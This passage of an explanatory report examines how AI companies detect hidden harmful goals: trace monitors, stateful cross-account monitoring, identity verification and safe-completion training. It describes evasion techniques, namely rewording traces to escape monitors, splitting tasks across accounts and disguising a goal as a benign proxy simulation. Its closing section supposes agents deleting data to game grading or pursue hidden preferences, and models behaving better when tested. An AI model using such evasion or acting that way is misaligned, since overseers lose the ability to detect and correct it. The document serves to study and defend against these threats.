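"None" is also weak evidence, because this test used fewer than 150 benign traces. The full set for split tasks had only 525 for evaluation. One false alarm among those would be a rate of about 0.19%, and at that rate only one flag in 21 would be correct. The benchmark is too small to show whether any monitor is accurate enough to act alone when harmful traces are this rare.

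### Adding a closer review

A company can screen traces with a monitor that uses little compute and send the ones it flags to a more accurate monitor, rather than acting on each flag directly. A false alarm from the first monitor then uses some computing time instead of interrupting an honest user.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the screen passed about 10% of traffic to a second model that used about three times as much compute. If screening one exchange takes one unit of compute, 100 exchanges take 100 units for the screen and 30 for the closer review, or 130 in total. Giving every exchange the closer review would take 300.

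A later version uses signals from inside the model as its screen, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, one flag in five would be correct, compared with one in 1,060. But these classifiers look for a few dangerous subjects, which is easier than inferring a goal from ordinary steps.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a different way to divide the work, with two thresholds on a classifier's score. The classifier, which needs little compute, decides the cases above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and a language model reviews only those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and uses more compute.

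Suppose a closer review of the 100,084 flagged traces had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag about 85 harmful traces and 1,000 benign ones. One in 13 would be harmful, and people could realistically read them all. But the review would have to be that accurate on traces the screen had failed to tell apart, which are probably harder than average. It also couldn't recover the six harmful traces that the screen had missed.

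OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 works in a similar way for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI reports that the monitor's overall recall on difficult test cases is 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It gives no false-positive rates with these figures, so readers can't work out what share of blocked answers were harmless.

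A screen based on subject would miss a proxy simulation, as would a narrower target for refusals. Even if the screen sent one on for closer review, that review would help only if the same trace contained evidence the screen had overlooked.

Review also takes time, so the harm-window score understates how useful early flags are. The score counts a flag as a decision to stop the agent. If a flag on the draft at message 8 only starts a closer review, the reviewer has five more messages before the agent opens Ana's private plans. With a window of two messages, the system might have to pause the agent until the review ends.

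People can be the last stage of monitoring if few enough cases reach them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work, though it is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, not by users. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents sent human reviewers about 1,000 of tens of millions of conversations over five months. That is fewer than one in 10,000, whereas the benchmark allows a monitor to flag up to one benign trace in ten.

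### Synthetic traces and a limited adversary

Gemma 4 26B wrote all the agent's new messages in the benchmark and made up the outputs of its tool calls. Results were broadly similar when other models served as monitors, so the findings don't depend on Gemma recognising its own writing. But every monitor read the same artificial traces, and Gemma may have written the outputs of harmful actions differently from those of benign ones, giving monitors clues that real traces could lack.

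Models also labelled where the harm window opens on split tasks. Claude Opus 5 chose the message, and when GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same traces, it chose the same message in 27. Of the 548 traces used for the matched refusals, only 212 kept the same starting point between an earlier round of labelling and the later one. A difference of a few messages can change whether a flag counts as early, so the window figures are much less certain than the recall figures.

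Pramod and colleagues tested deliberate evasion only in a limited way. They had a model reword parts of harmful traces while keeping the harmful actions the same, with up to five attempts on each trace. No more than 5 of the 40 traces in any test escaped the monitor. The test didn't allow changes to the actions, which a real adversary could also make. The researchers cite another benchmark in which the agent was the adversary, and 20 of its 40 attacks escaped a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor in all ten trials.

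The benign traces limit what the results can show about hidden goals. They record ordinary tasks, some of which start with the same step as a harmful one, but none repeats a whole harmful task for an innocent purpose. A monitor might therefore separate the two groups partly by subject. A test of proxy simulation would need pairs of traces with identical steps and different goals. Any monitor that reads only the trace would have an AUC of 0.5 on such pairs.

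## Evidence from accounts, identity and investigation

Two users with different histories can produce identical traces. One may have asked the same AI system about masonry paint last week, while the other runs a bakery. A monitor that reads only the trace can't use either fact, but the company running the system may know both.

Bayes' rule treats facts from outside the conversation like any other evidence:

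odds after = odds before × ratio for the steps × ratio for the outside facts

Both ratios are likelihood ratios. For the heat-flow program, the steps have a ratio of 1, so any change in the odds must come from the outside facts. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for the cake program actually want results for a slab. If 40% of them have recently asked about masonry paint, compared with 0.5% of those who want results for a cake, that question has a likelihood ratio of 80. Finding it in the account's history raises the probability that the user wants results for a slab from 1% to about 45%.

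A second fact changes the odds only if it adds information to the first, and only by that much. Staff at a paving company, including those who bake, probably ask about masonry paint all the time, so a paint question from the company's account is weaker evidence than the same question from someone else.

### What one account has done before

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of tests for monitors that use an account's history. A stateful monitor carries evidence forward across steps, sessions or accounts.

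The researchers wanted to measure how much a strong model helps somebody with a harmful task, and whether a company could detect that help. They call the first quantity misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate with a weak model alone

If a weak model without safeguards answers 25% of the questions correctly alone and 60% with help, the uplift is 35 percentage points. Easy questions can't reveal uplift, because the weak model already answers them correctly. Questions that no model refuses don't test the safeguards. In one leading misuse dataset, for example, two Claude models of the time answered more than 99.9% of the questions.

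Brown and colleagues therefore kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and three strong models answered identically when they didn't refuse. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates passed, leaving 50 questions in biology and some in cybersecurity. The researchers had no independent answer key, so if all three strong models made the same mistake, the benchmark would count it as correct.

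They cite people who got remote jobs under false identities, with AI systems helping on cover letters and interview questions, as an example of misuse that shows up only in a user's history. A single cover letter looks much like any other, but an account that requests them for many different applicants looks unusual, though a careers adviser's account would look the same.

An account doesn't always belong to one person either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. That account's history mixes their goals. The report also describes a small team with nine accounts, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work and contain no sign of the project that concerned Anthropic.

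### Weak signals from many accounts

A monitor can also compare accounts with one another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe one that works in four stages:

1. A standard monitor reads a request with its conversation and scores how suspicious it looks, from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
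3. The system compares this list with the centres of existing clusters of conversations. It adds the request to those that are close, or starts a new cluster if none is.
4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its clusters have gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second language model reads the most suspicious related conversations together. It then decides whether to allow the request.

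Evidence from other sessions counts only if several conversations in a cluster each reach a minimum score and the highest scores add up to more than a set threshold. Suppose a company has banned surprise parties, and Ana uses four accounts to plan one for Sam. Her requests score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the standard monitor refuses only requests that reach 0.8. If the cluster's threshold is 1.5, the total of 1.6 is enough for the second model to read all four requests together.

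Clusters also keep the work manageable. If a company has a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, the system compares each new request with 5,000 centres instead of a million conversations. Most requests never reach the second model. In the simulations, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay, and only the few requests that needed closer review were noticeably delayed.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 harmful cybersecurity projects, each spread over several accounts, in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations. They counted a project as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

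| Benign conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Projects caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught misuse about 30% earlier. With the larger amount of benign traffic, it took 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. However, the researchers assigned each missed project a detection time equal to the project's full length. The stateful monitor caught 85.0% of projects in this comparison and the standard one 68.3%, so some of the improvement may come from catching more projects rather than catching the same ones sooner.

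Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show by how much, because it gives results for the two amounts of traffic at different false-positive rates. False alarms also remain a problem, as they do for monitors of single traces. One simulated stream had 27,200 benign conversations, and a 1.47% false-positive rate would mean refusals in about 400 of them. Harmful projects would probably be much rarer in real traffic than in either simulation.

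Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that it sometimes put related requests in different clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to address both problems. The monitor also caught people who tried variations of the same trick from several accounts, which the researchers hadn't designed it to do.

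More fundamentally, clustering can't establish whether several accounts belong to Ana or to strangers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the same visible requests can fit either explanation, so a company needs independent evidence, such as a reliable link between identities, to know which is true. They note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy.

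A proxy simulation makes clustering even less useful. The monitor groups conversations by content, so it would probably put the cake program with other people's baking questions and the masonry paint question elsewhere. Even if both came from the same person, the second model might never receive them together.

### What a verified identity adds

A company can also make users' claims about who they are informative again by asking for proof, because lying then takes more than typing a sentence. In the school algebra example, 10% of the people who claimed to be teachers were cheats if pupils and teachers made the claim at the same rate. If the AI system could check a staff list, and only one of the 100 pupils got past it with a borrowed login, that pupil would be among 540 teachers, and the share of cheats would fall to about 0.2%.

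OpenAI and Anthropic offer more access to some users who pass such checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, has three tiers for security work. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), has Blue and Red tiers. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and a bank-style know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies that apply provide details about themselves, describe their intended use and accept legal terms.

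For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers vetted organisations' use of its main models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026.

| Programme | What the company checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, and a statement about account security | Fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware |
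| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The same, plus evidence of experience, such as certifications or a redacted test report | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security, for up to 75 users in an organisation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, individual cyber access | Government ID, a know-your-customer check and account security | Cybersecurity capabilities that ordinary accounts lack |
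| OpenAI, biology research | Details of the organisation and its proposed uses | Legitimate life-science work with OpenAI's main models |

None of these programmes removes every restriction. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some legitimate requests blocked. Its rules for every tier prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent". Because the last rule depends on what users state, it can't be used to detect a hidden goal.

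A passport proves who someone is and a certificate proves that they passed an exam, but neither shows what they want from today's request. The staff list stops pupils from posing as teachers, but a teacher can still do their own child's homework. Applicants also have to describe their intended use. A company can compare that description with their later work, but the description is still only what they say their purpose is.

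Activity on an account may not even come from its owner. Anthropic points out that when someone steals the key that lets a company's software use an AI model, the service attributes the thief's activity to the key's owner. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme since September 2026 to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device. The passkey makes impersonation harder but provides no evidence about the goals of the device's owner.

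Verification, like the narrower targets for refusal, applies only to subjects a company already considers sensitive, so a proxy simulation about baking would never trigger it.

### What investigators could and couldn't establish

Human investigators can combine account records, identities and the content of several conversations, then look for contradictions. Two cases in Anthropic's report illustrate how much evidence this can add and how much doubt can remain.

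In the first case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for help with price quotations, tender documents and searches for suppliers. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane". The user described one order as being for civilian medical research. Elsewhere, the user had Claude write briefings to their director that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Some orders also cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers.

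The briefings are strong evidence of the scheme's purpose, because the user had no obvious reason to invent a plan to break the rules when writing to their own boss. The evidence about where the goods were going is weaker. Anthropic judged the buyers "likely" to be government and defence customers, but it couldn't confirm any such connection for some orders. Investigators also benefited because the user had the AI system write the incriminating documents. If the user had written them by hand, investigators would have seen only the mundane requests.

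The second case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus. Such research could contribute to vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Because of this combination, Anthropic investigated further and traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access from countries where the company doesn't offer its services.

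In this case, the institution, the accounts and the route of the traffic made the work more concerning but did not establish its goal. Anthropic inferred from later documents that the research had gone beyond a proposal. It was much more cautious about motive, and wrote of the scientists in this and four other biology cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

Asking the scientists might not have settled the matter either. Anthropic compares such work to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors hadn't told them the programme's purpose. A researcher in that position could pass an identity check, give an honest explanation and still be wrong about what the work was for.

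An institution's reputation is also weak evidence about any one project. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse.

Anthropic sometimes acted without determining the user's goal. In two other biology cases, which involved toxins that could have medical uses, it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use its services. Proving that somebody connected from a prohibited country is much easier than proving why they wanted to redesign a protein. But a ban on those grounds doesn't confirm the suspicion that led to the investigation.

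Published cases, like flagged traces, include only what somebody detected, so they can't show how often investigators miss a hidden goal. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, and it doesn't say how many investigations cleared the user. In the biology cases it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

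### Privacy, unequal access and wrongful suspicion

To use evidence from outside a conversation, a company has to know more about its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built scores everyone's requests and stores the suspicious ones to compare with other people's. In the simulation with more benign traffic, it caught about 11 percentage points more of the harmful projects than a standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. That gain is useful, but the researchers measured it on simulated users, so the experiment couldn't measure how much privacy real users could lose.

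Some honest users have good reasons for wanting no record of their conversations. They may be working on an unreleased product or with patients' data, and stored conversations can leak. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse in dual-use biology. Its cyber programme also generally requires retention, with an exemption for some organisations' internal use. The company plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. This would reduce the number of copies Anthropic holds, but the work of the organisation's employees would still be recorded.

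Verified access also favours people in established institutions. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers to qualify for the middle tier. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A capable student with a harmless project may have none of the evidence that these programmes accept.

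More precise safeguards can reduce the number of people who need special access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later rewrote its rules to allow more benign uses. The change cut the number of blocked biology questions by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Users whose questions were no longer blocked got better service without giving the company any more information about themselves.

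A company is more likely to suspect people wrongly when it judges them partly by what others do. Suppose 30 students on a computer security course ask for help with the same exercise, and each request scores 0.4. Together the requests look much like one project spread over 30 accounts, so the company could refuse any student's request because of the other 29. A second model or a human reviewer might recognise the exercise, but only if the conversations mention the course or the reviewer can find out about it.

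Mistakes also matter more when they lead to a lost account instead of one refused answer. Anthropic lets people reapply to its cyber programme seven days after a rejection, but reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Someone whose key was stolen, or whose work resembles a stranger's, would need a way to see the evidence and correct it.

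How much of this is worthwhile depends on the work. Few people need help with attacks on a power grid, and a mistake could harm millions, so there is a good case for checking their authority and keeping records. The case is much weaker for heat-flow programs. Many people need them for ordinary work, and an identity check wouldn't show the company whether a baker wanted to bake or to paint a slab.

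## Limiting the answer instead of judging the goal

When an evaluator can't find out what a user wants, they can judge what the answer would let somebody do. The AI system can then give everyone the parts that would be harmless in anyone's hands and leave out any part that would be dangerous in some people's hands. OpenAI uses the term "safe completion" for an answer kept within these limits whatever the user's purpose.

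This approach also reduces the incentive to lie. If everybody gets the same answer, a false purpose gains the user nothing.

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The same question could come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project or building explosives, so training a model only to comply or refuse forces a guess about intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained that way, answered one version of a fireworks question in full and refused another that asked for the same information.

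### How the training rewards an answer

In OpenAI's method, every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has a written policy on which answers are acceptable. Training has two stages.

The model first learned from examples written by a reasoning model. Yuan and colleagues attached the policy to each prompt and had the reasoning model consult it before answering. The reasoning model could answer in full if the request was harmless, give general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricted the subject, or decline with a short reason and a safer alternative if even partial help would break the policy. Another model filtered out unsafe examples. The model in training then saw the prompts without the policy, so it had to learn to apply the policy from memory.

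The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two scoring models read the prompt and the final answer, and the reward is the product of their scores:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline answer. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A model can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining why it can't and offering a useful alternative.

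Suppose a policy forbids finished answers to homework, and somebody asks for solutions to the page of algebra problems. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A similar problem, worked through | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model would learn to work through a similar problem, whether a teacher or a pupil had asked. However, because the scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can make up for a small breach of the limit. An answer that also gave away one of the solutions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, slightly more than the fully compliant answer would earn. Only a safety score of zero rules an answer out however helpful it is.

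OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to fit the new method. The test used to be whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, a model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not instructions for stealing a car.

The user's purpose matters only if they clearly state a harmful intent. In that case, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

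### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in two pairs of models. The two models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, data and general ability, so GPT-5's improvement can't be attributed entirely to safe-completion training.

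The models answered about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking's safety was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

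The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the rating scale. A flat refusal scored 1, safety advice scored 2, and a concrete alternative scored 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives would almost inevitably score higher.

In a more independent check, three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

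| Result | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers called the remaining comparisons ties. Safety improved slightly and helpfulness improved a lot, which is good evidence that refusal training had made the models withhold answers people considered acceptable. These are OpenAI's own results from August 2025, and the company has since replaced the models.

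### When acceptable answers add up

The scoring models score one answer at a time, as did the graders in the comparison. A user who splits a task could therefore collect several answers that each stay within the limit but together exceed it, as Glukhov and colleagues' composition bound allows.

Limited answers add up to more help when they overlap less. If five answers about planning a party all advise Ana to book early and keep the guest list short, reading all five is barely better than reading one, but if each covers a different part of the plan, she may end up with most of it. The training might encourage answers that cover different parts, because it rewards every answer for being as helpful as the policy allows.

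A company could tighten every limit to allow for this, but honest users would then get less help, even those who only ask one question. Glukhov and colleagues' trade-off theorem implies that this loss is unavoidable when honest users want the same information the company must withhold.

A proxy simulation is an extreme case because no limit on the answer would give the benign user much more help than the harmful one. Suppose a company didn't want to help anyone with concrete slabs. When somebody asked about a cake, it could explain heat flow in words, provide the equation, write the program, or run it and return the temperature curve. Each of these would help a baker more than the one before, but it would also help somebody with a slab more. A limit can work for car theft, because somebody protecting a car can use an overview that falls well short of instructions for stealing one.

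### Why a milder mistake still matters

Limited answers can reduce harm without preventing all of it. Suppose five of the people who ask a question have a harmful goal. A refusal-trained model misclassifies two as honest users and answers them in full, but refuses the other three. A safe-completion model gives all five the same limited answer. If a full answer does 10 units of harm and a limited one does 2, the refusal-trained model does 20 units of harm in total and the safe-completion model does 10.

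If a limited answer does 5 units of harm, though, the safe-completion model's total rises to 25 and refusals are better. The refusal-trained model fails to recognise 40% of the harmful users, so limiting answers is better here only if a limited answer does less than 40% of the harm of a full one. The case for limiting a model's answers gets stronger as the model gets worse at recognising harmful goals.

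In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training slightly increased the share of unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although they think the additional failures were mostly minor. Among unsafe answers overall, the share with moderate or high potential for harm fell.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so extra minor mistakes alone can't explain its lower percentage. Its rate of moderately or highly harmful answers per prompt must have been at least 65% lower than o3's.

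These figures depend on graders being able to tell harmless general statements from useful clues, which is difficult for dual-use requests. In OpenSafeIntent, a different grader marked more than half of the models' vague answers unsafe.

When a proxy simulation is well disguised, a model trained to refuse harmful requests would recognise almost none of the harmful users, so even slightly reducing what the answer enables them to do would help. But the company would first need a reason to limit its answer to a request that appears harmless, such as a question about cake.

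### What OpenAI's models do now

OpenAI still tests its models on safe completions. The GPT-6 Astra system card has sections on safe completions in conversations and in agents' work, as does the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI says the improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request.

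However, the company still judges users. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. For these users, whether Astra answers depends on evidence from the account as well as on what the answer would contain.

OpenAI also continues to use outright refusals for the most dangerous subjects. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version, without the separate biology filters, rarely refused one high-risk task. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents the model's training as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring and filters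 that block requests.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public set of general rules for how its models should behave, asks models to consider both what an answer could do and what the user probably wants. The company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection tells models to use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions.

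The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's guidelines in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The new version also tells models to ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI said its current models don't yet completely reflect the update, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

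### Measuring usefulness and risk together

A company that limits answers needs to know how much useful help it still gives and how much risk remains. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes four measures for AI systems that assist with dual-use biology:

- accuracy on ordinary biology questions
- the share of legitimate questions on which the system intervenes with a warning, a redaction or a refusal
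- selectivity, which is Youden's J (the dual-use rate minus the benign rate) with every intervention counted as a refusal
- the share of questions testing hazardous knowledge to which the system delivers a correct answer

Mahato doesn't combine these into one score, because a gain in caution could then mask a large loss of access. "Uplift" here means the change in these measures when a safeguard is added to a system, whereas in human studies of misuse it means an increase in a person's ability to do something.

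One experiment paired each of two models with each of three added safeguards, making six set-ups. Two passed a test that required positive selectivity and intervention on no more than 20% of ordinary biology questions, with a margin for chance. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, one with a Gemini model that checked Claude's draft answers and the other with a simple filter based on features of the text.

The added safeguards passed only because Claude's existing safeguards had already refused all 47 dual-use prompts. The existing safeguards had also refused 21 of the 47 matched benign prompts, for a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. The text filter changed nothing, and the Gemini check intervened on two more benign prompts, which lowered selectivity by 4.3 points. Both additions would have appeared to work if Mahato had looked only at the final answers.

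Mahato then tried the same two set-ups on 104 new pairs of questions. According to the benchmark's labels, a model should answer one question in each pair and refuse the other.

| Set-up | Interventions on questions to answer | Interventions on questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's existing safeguards | 31 of 104 | 92 of 104 |
| With the Gemini check | 42 of 104 | 92 of 104 |
| With the text filter | 31 of 104 | 95 of 104 |

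This time the text filter caught three more questions without affecting any more legitimate ones. But both set-ups far exceeded the 20% limit on interventions for legitimate questions. They had met the limit in the earlier experiment because Mahato tested it on ordinary biology questions, and the set-ups intervened on less than 4% of those. A safeguard mostly burdens honest users whose questions resemble dangerous ones, so a test on easy questions misses most of that burden.

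An intervention also doesn't show what remains in the answer, since a redacted answer might still contain the important detail. Mahato tested language models from three families as verifiers, using answers with known changes, such as added or deleted details. When the verifiers scored several criteria at once, their scores moved in the right direction 36% to 59% of the time, short of the required 90%. In a follow-up, accuracy rose by about 8 points when the verifiers judged one criterion at a time and by about 11 when they used ordered categories instead of a continuous scale. Mahato still draws no conclusion about whether the safeguards removed dangerous content or reduced biological risk.

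Safe-completion training relies on a similar judgement, because its safety score has to reflect how much an answer reveals. Mahato didn't test OpenAI's scoring models, and people broadly agreed with OpenAI's safety results. But agreeing that an answer looks safe is easier than determining what an expert could do with it, so an independent check of OpenAI's severity ratings would be valuable.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

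One label for a whole exchange can't show whether the request was risky, the answer was risky, or both. In the algebra example there are four possibilities:

| Request | Hints only | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher wants an answer key | The system withheld useful help | The system did its job |
| A pupil says they want to cheat | The system limited the harm | The system helped a pupil cheat |

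A grader who scored only the answers couldn't tell helping the teacher from helping the pupil cheat, and one who scored only the requests would score the pupil's case the same whether the system gave hints or full solutions.

Refusal rates can also count harmless answers as failures. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in BioTIER and answered 99% of the safe ones. The model may have answered some of the other 34% of high-risk prompts with only harmless generalities, as a safe-completion model might.

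Scale AI, a data company that tests models for clients, scores requests and answers separately in its cybersecurity work. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders score the request before they read the answer. Otherwise the same request looks innocent or malicious depending on whether the answer is harmless or dangerous. The graders then score the answer by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm.

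One vendor says its evaluators score the conversation as a whole, so partial answers that add up to a working tool count as handing over the tool. Providing the same tool is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. The vendor is describing its own service, but scoring the request first is a sensible precaution against hindsight.

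Both scores would probably be low for a proxy simulation, because a grader reading a request about a cake would assume the user still had to supply flour and an oven.

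## When the hidden goal belongs to the model

Now suppose an honest baker asks an AI agent for the heat-flow program and receives it, but the agent chose some of the program's steps for a hidden purpose of its own. Menou's threat model also allows for this case. Asking the baker what the program is for or checking the account no longer helps, because the baker has nothing to hide.

Developers can still study the model itself. They can search its training data, rerun it with small changes, record its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Developers' main disadvantage is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

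### Four explanations for one action

A harmful action by a model isn't yet evidence of a hidden objective. Suppose a bakery asks an agent to fit the cake program to measurements from 20 test bakes in two ovens, and the agent deletes three of the measurements. At least four explanations would fit:

| Explanation | Why the agent deleted them | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It took them for duplicates | Evidence that they aren't duplicates |
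| Recklessness | They were in the way, and it didn't check whether anyone needed them | A clear instruction to leave the data alone |
| Gaming the grading | The program scores better without them | A score that doesn't depend on the fit |
| Hidden objective | They count against the oven it favours | Results that count against the other oven instead |

The trace could be the same in every row, so rereading it may not help. But the bakery's developer can rerun the agent with each change in turn. If the agent keeps deleting whichever results make one oven look bad, and nothing else affects what it deletes, the best explanation is an undisclosed preference for that oven.

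The explanations can overlap. An agent that games its grading is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and if it also conceals this, it has a hidden objective.

### Whether behaviour can fix a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure a system's goals objectively. They start from an earlier definition, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal. In the standard example, a mouse in a maze turns towards the cheese at every junction, so we can predict its moves by assuming its goal is to get the cheese.

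But many other goals would also explain the mouse's behavior. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, it may want to eat now or store food for later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. A researcher can rule out some of these goals by using another kind of cheese or another maze, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Goal recognition avoids this difficulty only because it starts from a list of possible goals.

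The definition also fails when the mouse's choices don't affect the outcome. If every path ends in the same black hole, a mouse that seeks black holes behaves the same as one that wanders at random.

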